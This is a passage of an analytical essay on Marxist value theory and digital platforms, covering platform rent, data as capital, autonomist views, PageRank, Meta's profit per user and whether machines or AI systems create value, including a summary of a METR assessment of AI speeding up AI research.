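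Parkhurst also denies that the need for legal protection shows anything about value. Nobody could charge for software without copyright, but nobody could charge for concerts without doors and security guards either, and that is no reason to think concerts have no value. Parkhurst takes "reproduction" in Marx's remark to mean a fresh round of production by industry. To reproduce Microsoft Office in this sense, a competitor would have to write a comparable program, which takes a great deal of labour. When a customer downloads another copy, Microsoft is only distributing what it has already made.

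Parkhurst is right about total value and about the doors, but his reading of "reproduction" is less convincing. Suppose the copyright on an office program expires. Any firm may now supply the program by copying it, so the labour needed to supply a comparable program falls from many thousands of hours to a few minutes, even though the technology hasn't changed. On Parkhurst's reading, the law therefore helps to determine how much labour is socially necessary. Rigi could reply that income that depends on the law in this way is what he means by rent.

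Parkhurst's own example also partly supports Rigi. The design, sound and programming of the mobile game *Candy Crush* cost about $100,000 by one estimate, and the game had brought in more than $5 billion by the end of 2018. Parkhurst calls the excess a superprofit, which any sufficiently efficient or monopolistic firm can earn. But even if the labour actually cost a hundred times the estimate, that would be only about 0.2% of the revenue. Rigi is wrong to say that the game has no value, but he may well be right that almost all the money it earns comes from somewhere other than the labour of making it.

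The argument that information has no value has limited force for a platform funded by advertising, because the platform sells access to users' attention, which nobody can copy. If information had no value, the platform's software and data would have none, but the advertising space could still have value.

### Data as commodity, capital or asset

In *When data is capital*, Sadowski finds two common economic views of data. Some writers treat it as a commodity that users produce and companies sell. Others treat it as a raw material, and so as constant capital. He prefers to see it as a separate form of capital, like the social capital described by the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu. Social capital consists of useful connections, which a person can sometimes turn into money.

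Sadowski's evidence is how companies behave. They used to delete data to save on storage, and now many collect it before they have a use for it. He quotes the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who said in 2017 that large companies sometimes launch products "not for the revenue, but for the data", and make money from the data through a different product.

This is good evidence that companies prize data, but it doesn't explain their profits. If nobody worked to produce a record of where a phone spent the night, the record has no value to pass on as constant capital, however useful it is. The employees who clean and sort such records may add some value. Bourdieu's sense of capital doesn't explain the profits either. A friendship with a banker can also be turned into money, but that doesn't show who produced the money.

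Sørensen lists Nick Srnicek, who popularised the term "platform capitalism", among the writers who treat platform profit as rent. On that view, data is an asset that earns income because other firms lack it. Autonomists also speak of rent, but they think social life as a whole produces the value. The same data can be a means of production, a commodity and a source of rent. A company that knows a woman is expecting a baby can use the record to choose her advertisements, sell a copy to a data broker, and benefit because its rivals do not know. Only the income from its rivals' ignorance is rent.

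### Rent and commercial profit in the same fee

Lin and Xiong's *How Non-productive Platforms Participate in the Distribution of Surplus Value*, published in a Chinese journal in 2025, combines the circulation argument with a theory of rent. They class a platform as productive if its employees make something it can sell, such as processed data or computing power for hire. They call the raw traces that users leave an "accidental spillover" with no value. They consider online shops, social networks and ride-hailing services mostly unproductive. These platforms earn commercial profit by speeding up sales, and collect rent because they control the online space where the sales take place.

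Lin and Xiong find several kinds of income in the fees that food-delivery platforms such as Meituan charge restaurants:

- A restaurant pays to join before the platform has done anything for it. They call this absolute rent, a charge for bare permission to enter.
- It then pays a commission on each order, which is commercial profit if the platform earned it by matching the restaurant with a customer.
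- A more efficient platform can charge a higher commission, just as better land commands a higher rent. This is differential rent.
- A platform may raise the rate for a milk-tea shop once the shop becomes popular. They call this monopoly rent, because it depends on the platform's power over the shop.

The scheme is more informative than a single label because it shows how one company can be both a merchant and a landlord, but it is hard to apply. Lin and Xiong note that a platform may waive its joining fee and recover the money through commissions, so the name of a fee does not show what kind of income it is. They also say that the online retailer JD.com takes a larger cut than its rivals because it delivers better. But they describe JD.com's logistics as productive, so some of the larger cut may pay for the work of delivery.

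Lin and Xiong's account of absolute rent has a more serious problem. Marx explained this kind of rent by pointing to industries that use more labour and less machinery than average. They produce extra surplus value, which the landowner can claim. Lin and Xiong say that platforms also spend mainly on labour. But they hold that labour on unproductive platforms creates no value, so using more of it there cannot produce extra surplus value. They also suggest that online merchants save on premises and so use relatively more labour. This could produce extra surplus value only where the merchants make the goods themselves, since on the circulation argument reselling creates no value either. Rigi, by contrast, thinks that information firms spend very little on labour and much more on equipment.

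Meta, Facebook's parent company, earned 97.5% of its revenue from advertising in 2022, which Lin and Xiong take as confirmation of their view. But that figure only shows who paid Meta, not whether its workers create value. Workers at a company that makes cash registers create value even though nearly all of the company's revenue comes from shops.

### What observation could show

Rent is easier to detect than other firms' surplus value. Cheaper steam power would end the waterfall's rent, and the equivalent for a platform would be losing its exclusive position while its service and costs stayed much the same. Lin and Xiong propose one such change, a rule requiring leading platforms to open some of their data to smaller firms.

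Suppose the owners of the invented platform have invested $2,000m and the ordinary return is 10% a year, which gives an ordinary profit of $200m. If a rule of this kind cut the platform's profit from $400m to $200m, the lost $200m was probably rent. The test would be imperfect, because rivals might improve their services at the same time, but a regulator could carry it out.

Even a perfect test would not tell us whether the platform's employees had created the remaining $200m, and neither would the size of the platform's profit. In Marx's theory, capital moves towards profitable industries until returns even out, so each industry's share of the total surplus value depends on how much capital it uses, not on how much surplus value it creates. Parkhurst gives the example of an unattended car wash, which can earn money for its owner without employing anyone to run it.

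The vulnerability of platforms does not settle where their profit comes from either. Robinson stresses that platforms depend on their advertisers' prosperity and on users who can leave, as they left the social network MySpace. This is a fair criticism of theories that make platforms seem invincible. But a machine-tool maker also suffers when its customers do badly, and nobody concludes from this that its workers produce no value.

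Parkhurst thinks only figures on costs, employment and sales can settle whether digital products have value, and Tonak also considers how much surplus value digital companies produce an empirical question. Such figures are necessary, but researchers have to decide which work is productive before they can use them. Papagiannaki, Philp and Wheatley (2026), in *Has UK capitalism transformed?*, reassess the British economy from 1992 to 2020 by separating productive from unproductive labour in official statistics. In any such study, moving advertising engineers from one group to the other would change total surplus value without changing the underlying statistics. In the example of the platform and its advertisers, the total would change from $3,000m to $3,400m.

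The economist Diane Elson, whom Sørensen follows here, holds that values "cannot be calculated or observed independently of prices". If she is right, no observation could show whether Robinson or Tonak is right, because they agree about every price.

They could still argue about which classification is more useful. Suppose every shoe company doubles its advertising to keep up with the others, and they sell as many shoes as before. Tonak's classification implies that the platforms' extra staff have created new value, while Robinson's implies that the shoe companies have just spent more of their surplus value on competing with one another. Robinson's description seems more natural, at least for anyone who wants a theory of value to explain what a society has available to share out.

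## Value as reputation and network position

Tonak and Robinson disagree about whose labour creates a platform's profit, but both measure value in labour time. Autonomist Marxists think labour time no longer determines value, whoever does the work. If they are right, there is little point in asking how many of the users' 2 billion hours on the invented platform count as labour.

### Production outside the factory

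Autonomist Marxism grew out of a movement on the Italian left in the 1960s. Mario Tronti, one of its early theorists, used the term "social factory" to describe how capitalist production had spread from the workplace to the whole of society. Maurizio Lazzarato later proposed the term "immaterial labour" for work that produces the "informational and cultural content of the commodity", such as designing a shoe or making it fashionable. Sørensen explains that autonomists claim this work is transforming the rest of the economy, not that most people do it.

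Michael Hardt and Antonio Negri conclude that labour time no longer makes sense as the basic measure of value, and Carlo Vercellone writes of a "crisis of measurement". The kind of problem they have in mind arises when a shoe designer draws on films she has seen, conversations with friends and the clothes of people on the bus. Her employer can time her at her desk, but nobody can say how many of her other hours, or other people's, went into the shoe.

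Vercellone also argues that profit is turning into rent. A factory owner brings workers together and directs their work. If people now cooperate and share knowledge without a boss, a company does not organize this activity and can only collect income from the results. Tim Christiaens applies the idea to platforms, which he says "privatize social cooperation and live off the rent".

This description does not fit Facebook well. Its employees designed the "Like" button, and its ranking software selects which of a user's friends see her posts. A company that arranges its users' interactions in such detail is closer to a factory owner than to a landlord.

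Rent is also hard to discuss without a measure of value. Marx could put the waterfall's rent at £10 because he could compare costs of £90 and £100, which in his theory ultimately reflect labour time. An autonomist could use money as the measure instead, and compare the hypothetical platform's $400m with the ordinary return on investment. That comparison might well reveal rent, but it would not show whether society as a whole or only the advertisers' workers had created it.

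Autonomists look for support in Marx's *Grundrisse*, notebooks he wrote in 1857 and 1858 and never published. In a section that editors later named the "Fragment on Machines", he considers what happens as scientific and technical knowledge accumulates in machinery. He calls this shared knowledge the general intellect, an expression he uses there only once, in English. Matteo Pasquinelli's *On the origins of Marx's general intellect* traces the idea to the socialist William Thompson, who argued in 1824 that machines could turn knowledge against workers. Italian radicals published a translation of the fragment in 1964 and have returned to it ever since, a habit that one of them, Paolo Virno, compared to a western hero quoting the Old Testament when he is in trouble.

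Marx does write in these notebooks that labour time "ceases and must cease to be" the measure of wealth. Fuchs objects that Marx is describing communism, since the workers in the passage have already taken back their own surplus labour. Pasquinelli reads the fragment as a hypothesis about a crisis of capitalism, which Marx did not repeat in *Capital*. On either reading, labour time stops measuring value when capitalism itself fails, whereas autonomists think that capitalism has continued without this measure. They may be right, but they need evidence from today's economy rather than from Marx's notebooks.

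Fuchs also argues that questioning the labour theory of value means questioning whether we live under capitalism, which he considers absurd. This doesn't follow, because someone can call a society capitalist on the grounds that private owners hire workers for wages, without believing that labour time determines value.

### Affection and share prices

Arvidsson and Colleoni (2012), in *Value in informational capitalism and on the internet*, argue that value on social media bears little relation to labour time, and that social media companies realise it mostly in financial markets rather than by selling commodities. In their account, value depends on the capacity to start and sustain "webs of affective relations", such as friendship, trust and attachment to a brand. These relations give people and companies their reputations, which investors price.

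Suppose one user spends an evening quarrelling with strangers, while another takes five minutes to recommend a tent to 300 friends who trust her about camping. A tent maker would probably pay more for the recommendation. Such examples make the claim about time attractive, at least as a claim about what advertisers will pay. Arvidsson's *General Sentiment* describes affect as a growing influence on how prices form, which is a more modest version of the claim and easier to defend.

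It is hard to explain a platform's value by reputation without also counting its users and their time. In P2P Foundation's *Towards a Reputation Economy*, a blogger who signs himself Poor Richard quotes an earlier draft of the argument. According to the draft, Facebook's value depends on the strength of its brand, not primarily on how many users it has or how long they stay. But the same passage describes the brand as an effect of the number of users and of how far Facebook enters their lives. Poor Richard objects that reputation only multiplies the value of work, so if the work is worth nothing, reputation adds nothing. This objection goes too far, since a celebrity can earn a good deal by lending her name to a perfume she had no part in making.

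The claim about financial markets was easier to believe at the time. Around the start of 2011, CBS News reported in *The Numbers Are Out* estimates that Facebook was worth about $50 billion. Its profit for 2010 was $606 million, so investors were prepared to pay more than 80 times a year's profit, a price that seemed to have little to do with advertising revenue.

Fuchs answers with Marx's idea of fictitious capital. A share is a title to part of the surplus value that a company will make in the future, so its price depends on expectations and can be far out of proportion to current profits. In June 2012 the stock market valued Facebook at $70 billion, though it had made a profit of $1 billion the year before, and Fuchs judged it overvalued. Meta (2026) reports a profit of $60.5 billion for 2025, when advertisers supplied 97.6% of its revenue. Fuchs was wrong about the price, but he seems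 to have been right about what a share is, since people who bought in 2012 acquired a claim on advertising profits that the company later made.

Fuchs is less convincing on brands. Arvidsson defined a brand's value as the present value of its future earnings, and Fuchs calls this circular because it defines value by value. The definition is not circular, because "present value" is an accounting term for a sum of money. Its weakness is that it assumes the earnings that a theory of platform profit is supposed to explain.

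A rising share price also adds nothing to what a society has available to share out. Suppose investors value the invented platform at $8,000m, and then enthusiasm for the brand doubles this to $16,000m while advertisers still pay $1,000m a year. An owner who sells makes a large gain, but all of it comes from the buyer. A high share price does help a company pay staff in shares, as Meta did in 2025, when it paid them $20.4 billion this way. But the other shareholders bear that cost, because each of them then owns a smaller part of future profits.

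### The figure of $0.7 a year

Arvidsson and Colleoni thought Fuchs's talk of infinite exploitation was greatly exaggerated. To show this, they divided Facebook's 2010 profit, which they gave as $355 million, by its number of users and got $0.7 each. That implies about 507 million users, close to the 500 million Fuchs uses in his reply. But CBS News reported that $355 million was the profit for only the first nine months of 2010. The full year's profit was $606 million, according to MarTech's *Facebook Files To Go Public, The S-1 Is Live*, which summarises the company's 2012 share filing. The Next Web gives 608 million monthly users at the end of 2010, so the corrected figure is about $1 per user.

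Meta now reports how many people use any of its main apps on an average day, so a fair comparison needs Facebook's daily users in 2010, which numbered 327 million. *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) puts Meta's daily users at 3.64 billion. For the latest twelve months, we can add Meta's $22.8 billion for the last quarter of 2025 to the $52.5 billion for the first nine months of 2026 reported by Yang (2026) on the Chinese news site DoNews.

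| Period | Net profit | Users | Profit per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to September 2010 | $355m | 500m | $0.71 |
| 2010 | $606m | 608m monthly | $1.00 |
| 2010 | $606m | 327m daily | $1.85 |
| 2025 | $60,458m | 3,580m daily | $16.89 |
| October 2025 to September 2026 | $75,249m | 3,640m daily | $20.67 |

One-off costs lowered both recent figures. The 2025 figure would be about $21 without a tax charge, and the latest would be about $23 without the $9.89 billion Meta set aside for a settlement with 48 US states over teenagers' mental health.

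Profit per daily user has therefore risen about elevenfold since 2010. Time spent can hardly explain this rise. Fuchs uses a figure of 10.5 billion minutes a day spent on Facebook in January 2011, or about 32 minutes per daily user. If profit had risen only in proportion to time spent, the average daily user would now spend about six hours a day on Meta's apps. Inflation explains part of the rise, but not most of it. On this point the later accounts support Arvidsson and Colleoni's argument that the money a platform makes bears little relation to the hours its users spend on it.

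The profit per user does not count against Fuchs's claim of infinite exploitation, because his rate of exploitation is infinite for anyone who receives no wage, whether that profit is $0.7 or $20.67. Neither amount shows who created the profit.

Fuchs objects that the calculation confuses price with value. He also points out that workers who make goods nobody buys have still worked unpaid hours for their employer, so exploitation cannot depend on what the goods sell for. This argument is persuasive for factory workers, but Fuchs has to show that Facebook's users are workers before he can extend it to them.

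It is odd that Arvidsson and Colleoni divide profit among users, since they believe that platforms realise value mainly in financial markets. Work in Progress' *Facebook is Not a Factory (But Still Exploits its Users)* (2012) instead divides a valuation of $100 billion among 850 million users and gets $117.65 each. This is closer to Arvidsson and Colleoni's theory, but a valuation covers all the profits that investors expect in the future, so the result is not a yearly sum, and adding it to each year's profit would count the same money twice.

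Their practical conclusion has held up better. They called the proposal to share out platform profits as a basic income a "toothless argument" because there was so little to share. Even $20.67 a year comes to less than six cents a day. Fuchs answers that he never meant to tax only internet companies. He suggests a levy of perhaps 1–5% on the profits of all companies, arguing that they all benefit from unpaid work.

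### Timing immaterial work

Fuchs also objects to the idea that affection can replace labour time. He argues that good relationships and reputations take work, and that this work takes time. George Caffentzis makes a similar point against the autonomists in a passage that Sørensen quotes, writing that creating immaterial products is "a process in time that can be (and is) measured".

Caffentzis is right that people measure immaterial labour. Lawyers bill by the hour, software firms plan projects in days, and platforms log their users' time more precisely than any mill owner could. Pasquinelli, who borrows a good deal from the autonomists, agrees that companies can measure and automate knowledge as successfully as they can manual labour.

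But timing work does not show which hours belong to which product. A comedian may post a joke in ten seconds after spending twenty years learning to be funny. Marx would reply that skilled labour counts for more, and that value depends on the time normally needed. That time can be worked out for cloth, because weavers make the same cloth repeatedly, but it is much less clear how long it normally takes to win the trust of 300 campers. Caffentzis has refuted the claim that immaterial work cannot be timed, but autonomists can fall back on the claim that the time does not determine what the product is worth.

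Fuchs offers some evidence that the time users spend matters. In June 2012 he used Google's planning tool to estimate the daily cost of advertising to people who searched for Michael Jackson and for Cat Power, a less famous singer, with a maximum of €10 a click. The tool predicted 112 to 137 clicks for Jackson, costing €900 to €1,100 in total, and about four clicks for Cat Power, costing €31 to €38. Fuchs concludes that popular searches, on which users spend more time altogether, bring Google more money.

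They do, but each click costs about €8 in both cases. Fuchs also reports that the most expensive search terms were insurance, loans, mortgage, attorney and credit, though "loans" takes no longer to type than "Cat Power". Total time affects how many clicks Google has to sell, but the price of a click depends on how much a customer is worth to the advertiser. If Fuchs replied that this concerns price and not value, the same would be true of his comparison of the two singers, and he could not use it to defend labour time.

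### PageRank and network value

The web supports the autonomists' argument better than Facebook does, because no company organised the people who made most of its links. *Google's PageRank Algorithm* (Pasquinelli, 2009) treats the formula that Google developed to rank web pages by their links as the best description of how the knowledge economy produces value. *Matteo Pasquinelli*, from the Institute of Network Cultures, summarises a talk in which he argued that a page has network value as well as use-value and exchange-value. Everyone who makes a link or runs a search adds to this network value without pay, and Google uses it to sell advertising. Pasquinelli calls the resulting income cognitive rent, and Google the "rentier of the common intellect". He adapted the idea from Guattari's notion of machinic surplus value.

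Rieder (2012), in *What is in PageRank?*, traces PageRank's method to the 1930s, when the psychologist Jacob Moreno asked people in schools and factories whom they liked best and drew their answers as networks. Later researchers also considered the standing of the person choosing. PageRank treats web pages the same way, so a link from a highly ranked page counts for more than a link from an obscure one.

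Suppose the web has only three pages. A links to B and C, B links to C, and C links to A. Now imagine a reader who follows a random link from her current page 85% of the time, and otherwise jumps to one of the three pages at random. (The 0.85 is called the damping factor.) A page's score is the share of her visits that it receives in the long run. The random jumps give each page 0.15 ÷ 3 = 0.05, and each page passes on 85% of its own score, which it splits equally among its links:

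- A = 0.05 + 0.85 × C
- B = 0.05 + 0.85 × A/2
- C = 0.05 + 0.85 × (A/2 + B)

Putting the second equation into the third gives C = 0.0925 + 0.786 × A, and the first then gives A = 0.388. The last column of the table shows what happens if A's author deletes the link to B.

| Page | Links from | Score | Score without the link from A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | C | 0.388 | 0.464 |
| B | A | 0.215 | 0.050 |
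| C | A and B | 0.397 | 0.486 |
| Total | | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Pages A and B have one incoming link each, but A scores nearly twice as much as B. A's link comes from C, the highest-ranked page, which links only to A, while B receives only half of what A passes on. Google can rank the pages using only these four links, all made by people who didn't work for Google.

The deletion changes every score, including A's, even though A has gained no new links. A link therefore has no fixed worth, because what it contributes depends on all the other links. This supports the autonomists' claim that collective products do not divide neatly into what each person put in, although the claim is not new and is also true of an assembly line.

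### Scores and prices

A score of this kind may not be value in an economic sense, because it is a share of a fixed total. The scores in both columns add up to 1, and they would still add up to 1 if the web had three billion pages and people had spent decades linking them. An economy can produce more value this year than last, whether we count it in hours or in dollars, but the pages of the web cannot all rise in the rankings.

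The calculation also ignores what is on the pages. If a program generated three pages of random letters and linked them in the same pattern, they would receive the same scores as A, B and C, even though those scores would reflect no affection, reputation or knowledge.

There is also no rate at which scores convert into money. If A is about mortgages and C is about sonnets, C ranks slightly higher, but Google will earn far more from people looking for A. Advertisers' bids determine how much. The ranking helps people find things, which gives them a reason to search with Google and gives Google an audience to sell. In Marx's terms, the ranking is therefore a use-value, and an input to a service that has a price. "Network value" is a reasonable name for this usefulness, but the usefulness is one cause of Google's revenue, not a new kind of value that Google collects.

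Members of the audience at Pasquinelli's talk objected that only the minority who publish on the web make links, and that Google also employs human evaluators to help with the ranking. This makes links less important to Google's success, but Google could still be collecting rent on them.

The more serious difficulty for the theory of cognitive rent is that links are public, so any rival can collect them. A resource open to every competitor yields no rent, just as the waterfall would yield none if every factory had one. If Google earns rent, it must come from something its rivals lack, such as its patents, its records of past searches or the habits of its users. Pasquinelli suggested three alternatives to Google's ranking: an index volunteers would compile by hand, an open version of PageRank, and a "trust rank". The open version would partially test his theory. If it were as good as Google's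 ranking and most people still used Google, any rent Google earns would not come from the ranking.

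## Whether machines and algorithms can create value

Software does most of the sorting, matching and pricing on a platform. If the invented platform switched off its ranking software, its 2,000 employees could not choose posts and advertisements for 10 million people by hand. It seems natural to credit the software with part of the $400m, though Marx denied that any machine creates value, however useful.

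### What a machine passes on

In his chapter on machinery, Marx writes that it "creates no new value, but yields up its own value to the product". Other workers' labour created that value before the machine reached the factory, so nothing that happens there can increase it.

Ranking software and other AI systems count as constant capital on this view. Software does not wear out as a spindle does, but it loses its usefulness once the company has something better. If one version of the platform's ranking software costs $10m to write and is used for a year, over 2 billion user hours, it passes on half a cent of value per hour.

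Marx knew that machines raise output and profits. He reports that a steam-plough did as much in an hour for threepence as 66 men did for 15 shillings. He thinks a machine works "gratuitously", as wind and water do, apart from its wear and running costs. It can also increase surplus value without adding any value of its own. A spinner who works twelve hours spends six of them replacing his wage. If new machines make his food and clothes cheaper, so that four hours are enough, his employer gains eight hours instead of six, although the day still produces only twelve hours of value. Marx calls this gain relative surplus value. In *Vectors for Workers*, Pasquinelli (2026) models his theory of automation on this part of *Capital*.

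Marx defines value by labour time, so machines create none almost by definition. But profit is a sum of money, and we cannot settle by definition whether a machine could be its source.

### The robot taxi

Wright (2021), in *Why Machines Don't Create Value*, defends Marx but begins with a thought experiment that seems to refute him. A taxi driver works for a company that makes a profit on his fares. The company puts him in a box, so that passengers can talk to him and pay him but cannot see him. It then replaces him with a robot that costs the same as his wage and drives exactly as he did. Wright adapts the case from Alan Turing's test of machine intelligence, which a machine passes if people cannot tell it from a human. Some invented figures for one day show the difficulty for Marx.

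| | Human driver | Robot driver |
|---|---|---|
| Fares | $400 | $400 |
| Fuel and car | $150 | $150 |
| Driver's wage | $200 | none |
| Cost of robot | none | $200 |
| Profit | $50 | $50 |
| New value added in the taxi, according to Marx | $250 | none |

If the driver's labour was the only source of the $50, the profit should have disappeared with him.

The two cases differ more in labour time than in money. Marx illustrates this by comparing 150 men, who together earn £3,000 a year, with a machine that costs £3,000. If the men work half of each day for themselves and half for their employer, they add £6,000 of value, while the machine contains only £3,000. Likewise, the robot contains $200 of labour but replaces $250. By Marx's measure, the day's rides are now worth only $350, and the company makes its $50 by charging more than they are worth. Wright's experiment holds fares fixed, so it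 shows that a robot can earn a profit at a given price, but not that the price would last.

### The replies Wright rejects

Marxists have several standard replies to this kind of example, and Wright thinks all of them fail. A popular one is that value is a social relation between people, and its substance is human labour by definition. Wright calls this dogmatic because it only restates the theory in dispute, and critics can as easily define a surplus in oil or corn. He is right if the question is where profit comes from. But the reply works against someone who says the robot creates value in Marx's sense, because that person has misused the word.

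Marx pointed out in a letter to Ludwig Kugelmann that every society has to divide its labour among different kinds of work. Some Marxists infer from this that money must ultimately refer to labour time. Wright answers that societies also have to allocate land and equipment. Other Marxists argue from the fact that every industry uses human labour, whereas only farms use combine harvesters. Wright rightly rejects this argument too, because an input can be present everywhere without being the only one that matters.

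Self-reproduction does not set humans apart either, since horses reproduce too and Wright can imagine a robot taxi that orders its own spare parts. Marx pointed to human goals when he contrasted the worst architect, who plans a building in his mind, with the best of bees. Wright replies that only behaviour matters to profit. This reply succeeds because the robot, by stipulation, behaves exactly like the driver. Having an aim may still be part of what makes an activity labour, as it seemed to be for the sleeping phone owner. But that would only explain why the robot is not labouring, and the $50 would remain.

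Unlike robots, workers can demand higher pay or go on strike. Wright notes that capitalists have been even better than workers at claiming a larger share of the surplus, yet no Marxist concludes that capitalists create it. On strikes, he answers that machines break down, which also stops profit. A breakdown is not much like a strike, since nobody can negotiate with a broken machine. Still, a strike shows only that profit depends on workers, just as Fuchs's imagined strike of users showed only that Facebook depends on its users.

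Wright is less convincing in answering the objection that humans control production. He quotes Marx's remark that the movement of machinery regulates the worker's activity "on all sides". But managers chose the machinery and its speed, so humans are still in control, even if the factory workers are not. A better answer is that if control created value, managers would create most of it, whereas Tonak, for one, considers managers unproductive in any industry.

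The last reply is that humans built the robot. Wright answers that they built it with the help of earlier machines, which were built with the help of still earlier ones, so there was never a purely human starting point. A simpler answer, based on Marx's own theory, is that the labour of the robot's builders is already included in the $200 that the robot passes on, so it cannot account for the other $50.

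### Working harder and working smarter

Wright's own answer is that the experiment compares two snapshots, whereas Marx's theory explains how profit changes over time. Profit rises when people work longer or harder, or when they find better methods that make the goods workers buy cheaper. He therefore extends the scenario to a time when Uber has switched to robots, its rival Lyft has kept its drivers, and people start wanting restaurant meals delivered. Lyft's drivers notice and carry food between passengers. Uber's robots do not detect the new demand, so Lyft's profit grows larger than Uber's.

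He concludes that humans have "universal causal powers" while machines have only particular ones, which he calls the causal powers thesis. He suggests that an item of constant capital picked at random would probably be something like a brick, a chair or a pen, which has no chance of working harder or smarter, while a human picked at random has at least some chance of doing so.

The story is plausible, but it explains only how the profit might rise from $50 to $60, and the puzzle was why there is a profit of $50 at all. Marx's spinner produces three shillings of surplus value every day by repeating the previous day's work. Wright admits that most workers mostly repeat the same tasks, and says that in doing so they "reproduce existing levels of surplus-value". In his experiment, the robot reproduces the existing level of profit in the same way.

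Working harder does not separate humans from machines either. A company can decide to lengthen a driver's shift from eight hours to ten, just as it can decide to run a robot for twenty. Wright could say that this exploits only the driver, but that argument is not about causal powers. His case therefore depends on working smarter.

Ross (2023), in *The Relevance of Marx's Value Theory in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, objects that Wright has confused profit with output. Einstein worked out special relativity in his spare time while employed at a patent office, and the theory later transformed industry. Wright would have to call him a tremendous source of profit, whereas Marx, according to Ross, would count only his paid work at the office. The office belonged to the Swiss government, so by Marx's definition Einstein's paid work produced no surplus value either, which makes the example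 stronger than Ross suggests.

Wright also accepts that his thesis might not hold for ever. Future robot taxis might notice new markets on their own. He would call such machines "hybrid capital", able to produce surplus value until they became obsolete. He wrote this in October 2021, when he could say that no existing machine came close to human powers.

### AI that speeds up AI research

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) bears directly on whether machines can work smarter. METR evaluates AI systems, and Anthropic makes the Claude models. Lorica (2026) summarises the findings in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Over 11 weeks, a small team examined internal performance data, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined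 tasks at about twice the previous pace, and that help from AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up. Faster growth in computing power did not explain the speed-up. The estimated pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous one depending on how the team analysed the tests, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when other companies' models were included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

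In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates that doubling the overall pace currently takes roughly ten times as much work. Anthropic's staff put the figure at about twelve. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Models improve through better software and more computing power, so if computing power grows no faster than before, the software has to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Improving software takes both researchers' work and computer time for experiments. If these matter equally, doubling the rate of improvement with the same computer time takes four times as much work, and tripling it takes nine times as much. The easy improvements also run out sooner, which raises the amount of work needed.

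In 2021 Wright wrote that constant capital, including software, lacks "the general capability to notice ways to get more outputs for fewer inputs". A training method that produces a better model from the same computer time gets more output from the same input, and AI now does much of the work of finding such methods.

The causal powers thesis depends on a difference between carrying out a task and improving the way people carry it out, but in AI research the improvement is the task. This weakens the reply Wright could make that the researchers are the ones working smarter and AI is only their tool, as the steam-plough was the farmer's. A better reply would be that much of METR's evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, unlike noticing that people would like hot meals delivered. Human powers may still be more general than those of any machine, but machines can work smarter in at least one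 industry, and by Wright's own criterion the models that do so are already hybrid capital there.

However, METR measured the abilities of models, whereas Wright's thesis is about profit. If every AI company speeds up equally, customers may get the whole benefit through better or cheaper models, and the companies' profits need not rise.

### Competition and the price of a robot's work

Ross argues, mainly from this kind of competition, that machines cannot be the source of profit because they are commodities that any firm can buy. If a robot earns more than it costs, other firms will buy the same robot and offer the same service, and the price of the service will fall until it only covers the robot's cost. In the taxi example, fares would fall from $400 to $350 and the $50 would disappear. The argument does not depend on human creativity, so it applies to the cleverest AI system as much as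 to a power loom.

Only a monopolist could keep the gain from using a machine. If one company has a robot driver that costs $100 a day and nobody else can get one, it can still charge $400, because its rivals with human drivers charge that much. It makes a profit of $150, while they make $50. Ross says that the monopolist takes the extra $100 from its competitors.

This is true only if it takes their customers. A rival that keeps its passengers still earns $50 a taxi, just as the steam-powered factories in Marx's example still earn £15 when another factory uses a waterfall. If Ross insists that the extra $100 must come from value that somebody's labour created, he is relying on the theory he set out to explain.

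Competition does not normally reduce profit to zero either, because firms stop entering a business when the return falls to what they could earn elsewhere. In Marx's theory, too, competition evens out returns between industries. A company with robot taxis would therefore make an ordinary profit. Ross could say that workers in other industries created that profit, but this does not follow from competition alone.

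### Why competition leaves a profit on labour

A taxi company makes the same $50 profit on a robot as on a driver if each costs $200 and brings in $250 after fuel and car costs. If competition removes the profit on the robot, it would presumably remove the profit on the driver too, because other firms would hire drivers until fares fell or wages rose.

Ross replies that the capitalist class has a monopoly on the means of production. Workers can sell only their ability to work, so they have to accept wages that cover little more than their upkeep, and the employer gets the rest of what they produce for nothing. *A Reconsideration of Surplus Value, Machines, and Profit* (2022), a letter to Cosmonaut, the magazine that published both Wright and Ross, draws a slightly different contrast. It grants that machines create value but says that capitalists have to pay for that value when they buy the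 machine, whereas workers cannot charge for the surplus value they will create.

Both arguments explain why workers are in a weak position, but not why competition among employers doesn't eliminate their gain. Unemployment may keep drivers' wages down, but it does not stop taxi companies from undercutting one another's fares. Something else, such as the cost of starting a company, has to limit the number of companies, and that limit would protect the owners of robots just as well. On Ross's account, profit seems to come from owning scarce means of production, and robots are means of production. The letter has a similar gap, because if the buyer of a robot pays for everything it will earn, the profit goes to the robot's maker, who is also a capitalist.

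Ross extends his argument to a hypothetical robot that can reproduce itself. It works ten hours a day, spending four hours maintaining itself and making its own replacement, and six making a widget. Since the robot costs its owner nothing, Ross reasons, competition will drive the price of the widget down to zero, leaving the owner with plenty of widgets but no profit. Ross regards this as slavery rather than capitalism, and holds that slaves produce no surplus value either.

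If a hired worker takes the robot's place, what she makes in four hours pays her wage, and the employer gets the other six hours' product for nothing. By the same reasoning, competition should drive the price of that product to zero too. It doesn't, partly because employers cannot produce more workers at will. But robots cannot multiply without limit either, because they need metal, land and electricity, and while they are scarce their owners can charge for the widgets.

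American slave owners sold cotton at a profit for decades, and the price did not fall to zero. In his chapter on machinery, Marx describes how the cotton gin, invented in 1793, allowed one Black woman to clean 100 pounds of cotton a day. He writes that each pound then contained "more unpaid labour" and sold at a greater profit. The woman was almost certainly enslaved, so Marx was willing, at least in this passage, to trace a profit to the labour of someone who had no labour power to sell.

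### An algorithm that nobody sells

Ross assumes that both the machine and its product are for sale. A rival can buy a robot taxi, but it cannot buy the hypothetical platform's ranking software because the company never offers it for sale. The software therefore has no price that competition could bring down.

Competition can still affect the price of the advertising space that the software helps to sell. If rivals write equally good software, they can offer advertisers the same results for less, and the advertisers get the benefit. If rivals cannot match the software, perhaps because they lack the records of what 10 million people clicked on, the platform is in the position of Ross's monopolist.

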